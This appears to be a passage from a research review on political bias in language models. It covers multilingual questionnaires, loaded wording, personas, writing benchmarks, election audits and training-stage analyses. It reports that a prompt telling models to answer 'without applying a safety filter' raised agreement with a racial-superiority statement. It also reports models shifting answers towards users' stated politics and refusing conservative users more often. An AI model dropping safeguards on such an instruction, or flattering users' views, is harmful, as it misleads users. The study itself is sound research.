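The figure of 14.5% depends heavily on the judge. On a smaller set of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 86% as even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97%. The researchers checked 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini's rating in 11, often because the model had listed the requested arguments and then rebutted them.

The choice of model also matters more here than it does for the neutral point. About 31% of the pairs from Aya Expanse were uneven, compared with 1.2% of those from Mistral Large and 0.4% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. The judge did not favour its own passages when the researchers compared it with two others. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that switching models does not remove the gap, but judging by their figures, switching to Mistral Large or Gemini 3 Flash would probably remove most of it.

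In all 16 languages, models hedged the case against a position more than the case for it, adding more caveats and counterarguments. The gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale and was especially large in English and German.

### When a score near the centre is only noise

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models in 14 languages. The models were four sizes of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion). For each model, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and other features at each of three levels of numerical precision. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of drawing answers at random.

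The larger models were on the libertarian left, and the smallest was close to the centre. To find out whether the smallest model was centrist, Debevc and colleagues counted how often each model's most likely answer to a statement pointed in the libertarian-left direction. A model that ignored the content would score 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50% on both axes, while the largest scored 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones. The smallest model answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" to 79% of the economic statements, but its strong answers cancelled out, which put it near the centre.

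A model that always picks the first option ends up in the centre under this design. With the usual order of answers, it would score about 4.4 points towards authoritarianism on a social scale from −10 to 10, but reversing the order and averaging the two scores brings this to zero. The correction is sensible, but it means that a score near zero can't show centrism unless the individual answers are also checked. The largest Gemma model came closer to real moderation when the researchers told it to be a centrist. Its answers became milder but kept some consistency, as the share of strong economic answers fell from 61% to 21% while 64% of its economic answers still pointed left.

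Changing the language often moved the overall score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. This effect seems modest compared with the one in *Clash of Languages*, but the two results are compatible because language effects that differ by topic partly cancel out when combined into a compass score. Debevc and colleagues also found that Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German did, so there was no simple divide between widely used languages and others.

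### Loaded terms

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions called POLI-SHIFT to test whether a model's answers move towards the politics a prompt suggests, a shift they call ideological mimicry. They tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models chose an answer on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three LLM judges scored on the same scale. The judges' median score correlated at 0.85 with the median score of three human annotators.

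In the first experiment, only the contested terms changed. One version of a question asked about British military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other asked about aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". For each topic, the researchers designated one side as the pro side, which in this example was the side supporting the aid. Answers were on average 0.74 points closer to the pro side when the question used that side's terms. The change of terms moved the answer across the midpoint in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models, compared with 4.2% for the closed models.

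The models behind that second average differ widely. With fixed answer options, GPT-6 Luna changed sides on 20.9% of the pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on at most 0.9%. These are small, fast models, and the strongest models of late 2026 might react differently. Models changed sides less often in free text than with fixed options. The free-text rate for the open-weight models was 9.8% of pairs, but it ranges from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which judge scores the text.

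Loaded terms are a bigger problem for an overall score than ordinary paraphrases, because their effects don't cancel out. Across all ten models, free-text answers switched sides in the expected direction in 7.2% of pairs and in the opposite direction in 0.3%.

Some of these shifts may be justified. "Unprovoked invasion" contains a claim about who started the war, and a model that accepts this claim has a better reason to support military aid. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their terms can carry such assumptions, so the result shows sensitivity to loaded wording rather than a failure to recognise that two questions are equivalent. The shift is harder to defend when the terms name the same thing and the user wants the policy assessed, because the user's label is not evidence about the policy.

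### Built-in premises

In the second experiment, the prompts contained whole assumptions, and the average difference between the two sides was 1.14 points. With fixed answer options, one item stated that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers. Someone could agree with both claims, or rate them differently, without being inconsistent, so the difference is not simply a stronger version of the terminology effect.

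The raw ratings suggest that the models' leans often persisted. The open-weight models gave the pro-side statements an average agreement of 4.29 out of 5 and the opposing statements 2.47. Reversing the second figure, so that disagreement counts towards the pro side, gives 6 − 2.47 = 3.53. This is 0.76 points lower than the first figure, but both are above the midpoint of 3, so the average answer stayed on the pro side. In 71% of the combinations of topic and country, these models agreed with the pro-side statements and disagreed with the opposing ones. In 20%, they agreed with both sets, and these cases are the most likely to reflect a habit of agreeing.

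In free text, the prompt took the claim for granted, for example by asking how immigration depresses wages, so a model that answers the question as asked will support that side. The effect ranged from 0.70 points in GPT-6 Luna to 2.21 in Mistral Large. It probably measures how readily a model accepts a disputed premise. This matters because a user who asks a question this way may take the answer as confirmation.

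An instruction to accept premises can have a similar effect. Debevc and colleagues included a prompt that told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, this prompt raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-option scale, and with a statement about astrology by 1.20. The researchers picked out these statements after seeing the results, so the increases may be inflated. Still, because agreement also rose for the astrology statement, the change looks more like general compliance than a political shift.

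### The user's stated politics

For the third experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put one of 2,700 short user biographies before questions from national election surveys. The biographies combined different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and education levels. All eight models with enough usable answers gave "liberal" users answers further towards the pro side than they gave "conservative" users. The gap ranged from 0.61 points in Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 in Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

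The prompts leave it unclear whether the shift is an attempt to please the user or a prediction of how that person would answer. They open with a sentence such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", add the person's education and politics, and then ask a survey question with numbered answers. If the model took this as a request for a prediction, the shift would be a correct reading of the task. The two possibilities call for different remedies, and a prompt that explicitly asked for an assessment independent of the user's views would help to separate them.

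On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 26% of the prompts with a conservative biography and 16% of those with a liberal one. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model answered both versions, the gap in the answers was nearly the same, at 0.58 points. But the difference in refusals is itself unequal treatment, and an average of the completed answers does not show it.

### Personas and system prompts

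A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application's operator places before the conversation. It can assign the model a political role, or persona, which is a stronger intervention than mentioning the user's politics. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) assigned 12 political personas to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, and gave them a 70-item questionnaire. The persona accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% on either.

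Bućan and colleagues point out that Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result, with the choice of model accounting for more than 90% of the variance. That study kept the persona fixed and varied the wording. An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose two models have economic scores of −2 and −3, so the variance between them is 0.25. If rewording moves each score up or down by 0.2, it adds a variance of 0.04, and the choice of model accounts for 86% of the total. If personas instead move each score up or down by 6, they add a variance of 36, and the model's share falls below 1%, even though the two models still differ by one point.

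Shares of variance therefore show which factor matters most only within the range of changes that a study includes. Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that span the political spectrum, so the persona was likely to account for a large share. Their result also shows that all seven models followed the instructions, since a model that held its position or refused would have reduced that share. Similarly, language outweighed the choice of model among 16 languages and 11 models, but a study with fewer languages or more varied models could find a smaller ratio between the two effects.

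Personas without an explicit ideology have a weaker effect. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models answer the PCT as 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker. The answers spread out, more widely in the larger models, but most remained on the libertarian left. Adding "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions moved Llama 3.1 70B 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 points towards authoritarianism. Adding "left-libertarian" moved it only 1.0 points to the left and 1.9 points towards libertarianism.

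This doesn't necessarily mean that the model follows right-wing instructions more willingly. A model that starts on the libertarian left has further to move to reach the opposite corner, and Bućan and colleagues show that personas can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by how far the model moves or by how close it gets to the target. But distance can't explain every case. Three of the four smaller models moved to the right economically when Bernardelle and colleagues labelled the persona "left-libertarian". These models may have reacted more to "libertarian" than to "left", since "libertarian" on its own usually refers to supporters of free markets in American English.

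Larger models can also fail to adopt a combination of positions. When Debevc and colleagues assigned an authoritarian-left persona, the economic answers moved left, but the social answers hardly ever became consistently authoritarian. The right-wing authoritarian persona worked better on the social statements. Refusals don't explain this, since there were almost none in the written answers. Bućan and colleagues would not have detected the problem, because each of their personas changed only the economic or the social position.

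### Which leans remain

*Clash of Languages* and POLI-SHIFT share four topics, if gender equality and LGBT+ rights count as one. In the table below, the first column of figures gives the distance, in standardised units, between the two languages whose neutral points differ most. The last column gives the shift, in points on the five-point scale, when the terms change.

| Topic | Gap between languages | Even-handed pairs | Shift from loaded terms |
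|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.92 | 60–75% | 0.28 |
| Gender, LGBT+ rights | 1.04 | 60–75% | 0.66 |
| Climate change | 0.91 | 60–75% | 0.80 |
| Healthcare | 1.06 | above 82% | 0.83 |

Immigration is the topic most likely to show a lean that stays about the same size. All 11 models in *Clash of Languages* gave less even-handed help on it, and loaded terms shifted answers on it less than on any other topic in POLI-SHIFT. The older models in the ProbVAA test showed no clear stance on immigration, but the evidence for this is thin. A small shift also doesn't prove that a model leans, because the answers of a model that is always neutral would barely shift either.

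The direction of models' lean on climate change is better established than its size. Support for environmental protection persisted through the paraphrases and negations in ProbVAA, and newer models argue more fully for environmental policies than against them. But a 0.80-point shift from a change in wording is a fifth of the scale's range, so a measurement of how strongly a model supports climate policy is hard to interpret without the exact wording. The evidence on gender is similar, but the neutral point also depends on language more than it does for most topics. There is little evidence of a persistent lean on healthcare.

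The general lean to the libertarian left is more stable than most of these. In the larger models it persists when the language changes or the model is given an ordinary role, but not under an explicit political instruction. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model had an economic score of −2.7 by default, +6.9 with a free-market persona and −7.4 with a Marxist one, so a test of the default model is very weak evidence of how an application will behave if its system prompt assigns it a political role.

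## Evidence from open-ended writing and chatbots in use

People ask chatbots for an essay on the death penalty, a post about immigration or advice on a Senate race, and the answer can take one side, both or neither. Few ask them to choose between "agree" and "disagree", as questionnaires do, but the leans that researchers find with questionnaires often appear in open-ended writing too. The size of these leans depends heavily on the request, and some newer models write mostly balanced text unless an instruction interferes.

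### From real requests to a test

To study such writing on a large scale, researchers combine a list of issues with a list of writing tasks and have a program classify the resulting texts. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, took both lists from real use. They gathered 1.77 million opening prompts from five collections of conversations with language models, used filters and GPT-4 to find about 32,000 on political subjects, and grouped the similar ones. From these groups they drew 212 issues, such as capitalism and AI regulation. Four annotators then turned the writing requests into templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing related details and any words that favoured a side. They kept the rest as users had typed it, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem".

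The result was 3,916 templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), which makes 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts. For their experiments, Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt, so every model wrote 5,000 texts on each version of each issue.

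Llama 3.1 70B sorted the texts into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. On 500 texts that the researchers labelled themselves, it scored 0.77 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights all categories equally and has a maximum of 1. Merging "only" with "mostly" on each side raised the score to 0.88. The classifier almost never confused a text in favour with one against, so its errors affect the measured strength of a stance more than the measured direction.

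A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its texts on the neutral version fall into one category. This is a looser standard than the five tests in ProbVAA, because a model can meet it even if up to half of its texts fall into other categories. It is also too strict in one respect, because a model whose texts are 40% "only in favour" and 40% "mostly in favour" has no default stance, although 80% of its texts support the same side.

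### What models wrote by default in 2024

In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and seven models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. Each model had a default stance on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had the most, with 69 neutral, 67 in favour and 44 against. It wrote most negatively about subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, where hardly anyone would want balance, and it stayed neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it also wrote consistently in favour of gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree.

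Some of the issues name a goal but not a policy. Almost anyone might write favourably about "helping the homeless", including people who would oppose a specific housing programme. A positive text on such an issue is therefore weaker evidence of a political lean than support for a specific tax or ban.

For 20 issues, the researchers compared the texts with the answers of American voters on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on political questions. They scored both voters and models on each issue as the share in favour minus the share against, which ranges from −1 to 1. The models' scores differed from those of Democratic voters by about 0.3 on average and from those of Republican voters by about 0.8, and they were closer to the Democrats' scores on 17 of the 20 issues. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the largest model of each family opposed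 it more strongly, scoring between −0.51 and −0.47. These results agree with the left-wing lean in questionnaires, though the 20 issues happened to appear in both sources and may not represent American politics as a whole.

A model's default stance also affected the texts users received when they asked for the other side. GPT-4o-mini followed the requested direction on 167 issues with positive prompts and on 197 with negative ones. But the more often it wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request, with a correlation of −0.65 across issues. The model often added an unrequested caveat.

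### The Swedish election of 2026

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted IssueBench to Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election. They took 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications, added ten of their own, and translated 77 of IssueBench's templates into Swedish. With three framings and six models, this came to 148,302 requests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the GPT model OpenAI then called "chat latest". Each model answered every prompt once, at a temperature of zero, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the texts. The team had not yet finished checking that classifier against human coders.

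GPT wrote mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote purely supportive text at least half the time on 50, and DeepSeek did so on 38. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral ranked the proposals similarly, while Grok's ranking differed most from the others. The table shows some of Grok's largest differences on a scale from −2 (all texts purely against) to 2 (all purely in favour).

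| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | 1.22 | −0.03 |
| Courts may sentence children to prison | 1.40 | 0.63 |
| Sweden introduces a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Sweden repeals the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

On average, the other five models supported both proposals on gender, although the two point in opposite political directions. The prompts probably explain much of this. For example, one "neutral" prompt requested an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is only one side of the issue. No model opposed any of the 107 proposals in half or more of its neutral texts, even though the proposals included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO. So the tendency to agree that distorts questionnaires can also distort writing tests.

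Grok's difference from the other models on migration and crime may partly reflect compliance. The examples that Bruinsma and colleagues give on these topics are all restrictive proposals, and a model that readily writes in favour of anything would score high on them. The gender results are more convincing evidence of a political lean, because Grok leaned against the liberal proposal and for the conservative one. DeepSeek also wrote many purely supportive texts without departing from the other models' ranking, which suggests that compliance alone doesn't explain Grok's difference on migration and crime.

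All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, but Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. The differences between parties were not statistically significant for any model. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma concludes that the models can't be said to support any party.

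That conclusion fits the results, but the measure was unlikely to show anything else. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, 1 or 2 and averaged its distance from the model's score. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, whichever side they were on. The closest party would be the one that most often chose a mild answer. GPT is close to this case. Opposite leans can also cancel out over 97 proposals, so a model could lean clearly on single topics and still produce this result.

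### One test under four conditions

In 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which Gab markets as a conservative model), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

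The Post's system prompt limited answers to 30 words and asked for language at a ninth-grade level (about age 14). A critic then repeated the test with two of the models, removing these conditions one at a time.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | about the same | 38.0% |
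| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A change in scoring is unlikely to explain the drop, since the LLM judge in the replication matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. The 30-word limit clearly matters, because it leaves little room for a second side. Another instruction was not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" encourages one-sided argument. The tests of single sentences were too small to settle this.

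The last row differs from the others because the critic changed the questions and not the instructions. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Most Republicans also oppose this, so a model's opposition to it is poor evidence of a left-wing lean. The percentages are consistent with 150 answers per model before this step and 95 after it. If those counts are right, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in about 36 of the 55 removed answers, or 65%.

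The critic mainly argues that practically nobody asks a chatbot for 30 words at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* raised a similar objection to an earlier questionnaire study, whose prompt was so restrictive that the model never declined to give an opinion. One argument for short answers is that a word limit forces the model to put one consideration ahead of another, and a reader who looks only at the first sentence of a long reply gets something similar. A count of the arguments would miss a model that mentions both sides every time but still recommends the left-wing policy whenever someone asks it to choose.

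The replication's second analysis supports that worry. Under the most favourable condition, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left-leaning side, although only 21.1% failed to consider the other side seriously. For Claude Opus 4.8, the preference appeared in 29.5% of answers, all of which took the right-leaning arguments seriously. GPT-5.5 therefore still leaned left across the conditions, but its share of one-sided answers fell by four fifths.

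Which condition is more realistic depends on the use. A request without a system prompt is closer to an ordinary chat question than the Post's version, but consumer chatbots have their own system prompts. A news application that displays two-sentence answers could easily impose a limit like the Post's. Its operator should test with that limit in place, and the 15.8% figure would be misleadingly reassuring.

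### Direct questions and free replies

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the same stance in two forms, multiple-choice answers and free text, whereas the comparisons above change the instructions. It used WorldPOLL, a set of 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the position, then wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to post with a quote of the original. A separate model, Gemma 3 27B, judged whether the free texts expressed support, opposition, neutrality or uncertainty.

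The researchers checked how often the methods agreed in 2,000 cases from Gemma 3 12B. In 1,460 of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. Among these, the multiple-choice stance matched the reply in 59.8% of cases and the quote comment in 55.4%, and all three matched in 48.9%. The reply and the quote comment apparently matched each other in 75.8%, although the paper's text gives that figure for a different pair. This model's answers to direct questions, even when consistent, are therefore a poor guide to what it writes in response to a particular post.

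Many mismatches were less serious than a change of sides. Two annotators examined 90 answers from 30 of them. In 22 answers, the model expressed its stance weakly or with qualifications, so "neutral" and "support" were both defensible labels. In nine, the model said the post gave too little information, and in ten it responded to a side issue. Refusals occurred only with multiple choice. The annotators attributed only three of the 90 labels to errors by the judge, though a separate check found the judge right on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 quote comments.

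Political posts are also harder to interpret than the statements in a voting advice application, because they are short, often sarcastic or indirect, and in this test often machine-translated. The disagreement rate would probably be lower for plain policy proposals, and it comes from one fairly small model. Still, some leans held across all the methods. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4% of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%, while it consistently supported 42% of posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%. Most of the models also favoured posts by American Democrats over those by Republicans. As with rewording, a lean across many posts can persist even when the stance on a single post depends on the method of asking.

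### Election questions in voters' own accounts

All of these tests used prompts that researchers had written or selected, with no history of earlier conversations. A team at Princeton University used voters' own accounts instead. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension used each participant's account to ask about the Senate candidates, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. It asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

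Two LLM judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had used memory. To allow for random variation, the researchers measured the gap between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the gap between two answers produced under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Controlled tests in which users state their politics outright have produced much larger shifts.

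The project says personalised answers contain more partisan slant, but the first figure shows only that memory changes the slant. For a Republican user, moving a left-leaning answer towards the user's own party can bring it closer to the centre. In one example from Ohio, memory moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. In another, from Michigan, it moved a Democrat's answer from 0 to −3, and ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. A small average can therefore include some large changes, though two selected examples don't show how common these are.

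The results are preliminary, and the team expects that some numbers may change. Personalisation as a whole may also have a larger effect than memory alone, because ChatGPT often has access to the user's name, approximate location and usage data even with memory off. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers on a similar project at MIT consider it too early to draw definite conclusions about systematic bias.

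In the Princeton audit, the judges found open endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. A few weeks earlier, Convovo, a research and design studio, had tested two models by telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report on the test, says that across nearly 500 races Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The two results are compatible, because ChatGPT seldom recommends a candidate in answer to an ordinary question, but an application that demands a single name could get strongly partisan picks from either model.

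### What an audit of a live product cannot separate

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Most of the studies above have the same limitation, often for practical reasons. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) explains that most chatbots limited how many requests users could send when the project began, and that personalisation based on past chats was hard to remove.

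Results from the API and the chat window can differ substantially. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers agreed 2.1 points more often. None of the nine benchmarks measured political lean, but one tested whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, which is closely related to agreeing with a user's politics. On that benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chat window. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to the API requests made the answers about as variable as those in the chat window but did not close the accuracy gap.

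A chatbot's answer depends on the model, the hidden system prompt, any search results and the user's stored history. Suppose ChatGPT's answers about tariffs lean further left in November than in October. OpenAI may have changed the model or edited the system prompt, the search may have found different articles, or the user's stored history may have grown. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but an outside researcher sees only the final text.

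The Princeton team could estimate the effect of memory because ChatGPT lets users turn it off. This estimate may still combine several causes, since stored information about a user could also change what ChatGPT searches for. Search also makes it hard to identify the cause of Grok's answers in Convovo's test. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X in 41%. Its Republican picks may come from those sources, or from a political lean in the model that also shaped the searches.

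Repeating an audit later doesn't solve the problem. As *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, companies make many updates without announcing them, so two audits under the same model name may have tested different versions.

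## At which stage of training the bias appears, and whether later stages remove it

Outsiders can't examine a commercial chatbot's training, but some developers publish their models at several points in training, and a few also publish the training data, so researchers can test a model after each stage to see when a political lean appears. Two such studies seem to disagree. One traces the lean to pretraining, while the other concludes that supervised fine-tuning sets the stances a model expresses.

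### The political content of OLMo 2's training data

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2, an earlier version of Olmo 3, with its training data. *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) took large samples of English documents from the data for each training stage. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" includes documents unrelated to politics.

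| Stage | Documents | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning per right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining on higher-quality text | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| SFT | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| DPO | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

Political documents make up 6% to 7% of the pretraining samples and about 2% of the samples from later stages. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage, but the ratios are uncertain because political documents are rare. On a set of news articles with human labels, the classifier marked 14.1% of the neutral ones as left-leaning. Its error rate on ordinary training data must be much lower, since it marked only 2,863 SFT documents, or 1.5% of the total, as left-leaning. But mislabelling just 1% of the neutral SFT documents this way would account for about 1,900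 of those 2,863.

Some of the "left-leaning" text is also mainstream science. In the late pretraining data, the left-leaning documents on climate mostly explain that emissions are warming the planet, while the right-leaning ones question the temperature records. On evolution, the right-leaning documents defend creationism. Balancing the two sides on these topics would make the data less accurate, so a left-to-right ratio above one isn't always a fault.

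Ceron and colleagues then gave the ProbVAA statements to the 13-billion-parameter model after each training stage. The original test discarded unreliable answers, but they kept every statement and gave consistent answers more weight. The model's stances on the eight policy issues were nearly the same after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning. It favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy. It opposed liberal economic policy, restrictive migration policy and restrictive financial policy, and was neutral on law and order. The base model leaned the same way on most issues, but more weakly.

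Finally, they compared the models' stances with those in the training data. For each policy, they counted the political documents that supported it (S) and opposed it (O) and computed (S − O) / (S + O). The scores from the pretraining data had a correlation of 0.88 with the base model's stances, and those from the DPO data had a correlation of 0.93 with the DPO model's stances.

### The case for pretraining, and its limits

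Ceron and colleagues conclude that the bias probably forms during pretraining. Most of the political text is in the pretraining data, the base model already leans in the same direction, and the correlations hardly rise in later stages. Most developers also use similar collections of web pages, which could explain why models from different companies lean similarly.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only eight points, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. A high correlation also doesn't show that the model learned its stances from the data. The document shares that Ceron and colleagues publish imply that if a respondent fully supported the four policies the model favours and fully opposed the other four, their answers would correlate with the pretraining data at about 0.88, the same as the base model's. Someone with conventional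 left-wing views would therefore match the data well without having read any of it.

The same figures could also support the opposite conclusion. The models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning correlate at 0.94 to 0.96 with the SFT data, but only at 0.84 to 0.88 with the two pretraining datasets. Eight data points are too few to support a firm conclusion from this difference either.

The classifier that labelled the documents' stances is another weak point. Its average macro F1 was 0.65, ranging from 0.83 on migration to 0.53 on law and order. The base model's stances are also hard to measure, because it never gave consistent answers across all versions of a statement. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether later training strengthened the stances or only made the answers more consistent.

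Researchers can avoid this last problem by comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to paired sentences instead of asking it questions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 780 saved versions of models, using pairs such as one sentence calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It was also stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. A model may learn such word associations more directly than a position on migration policy, so this is only indirect evidence about political stances. But the method would work equally well with pairs of political statements.

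### Following stances through fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation, and saved versions along the way. Each saved version wrote five free-form answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these three probabilities over all the answers on each topic.

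They describe the changes with two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in one of these probabilities over a training stage:

magnitude = probability at the end − probability at the start

Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.1 means the probability had essentially reached that value after a tenth of the stage's steps.

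On immigration, the results depended on the SFT data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral probability by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised it by 0.01 and raised support for immigration by 0.15. These shifts match the data, where 72.3% of the WildChat items related to the test questions were neutral and 67% of the related Alpaca items were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

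Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need a copy of the starting model as a reference. The table lists the drift magnitudes for support, opposition and neutrality, in that order.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, +0.01, −0.05 | +0.11, 0.00, −0.10 | +0.20, −0.01, −0.18 |
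| DPO | +0.07, +0.06, −0.13 | +0.02, +0.10, −0.12 | +0.01, +0.10, −0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, 0.00, −0.10 | +0.18, −0.01, −0.17 | +0.27, −0.03, −0.24 |

In the paper's results, preference optimisation usually changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but the size of the change depended on the topic and the method. The paper's conclusion that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no value drifts" fits abortion under PPO, but not climate action under SimPO, where support rose by 27 percentage points. Even on immigration, SimPO raised support by more than SFT on Alpaca did (0.18 against 0.15), and the paper treats the Alpaca result as an example of how SFT shapes a model. SimPO also reversed nearly half of the rise in neutrality that WildChat had caused. The drift times were not all short either, with 0.42 for climate support under SimPO.

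Where the changes are small, the preference data seem to be the main reason. In UltraFeedback and a second common dataset, the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style or length, so training on them puts little pressure on the model to change its stance. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by creating 9,453 pairs in which one answer supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 in the WildChat-trained Llama, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged.

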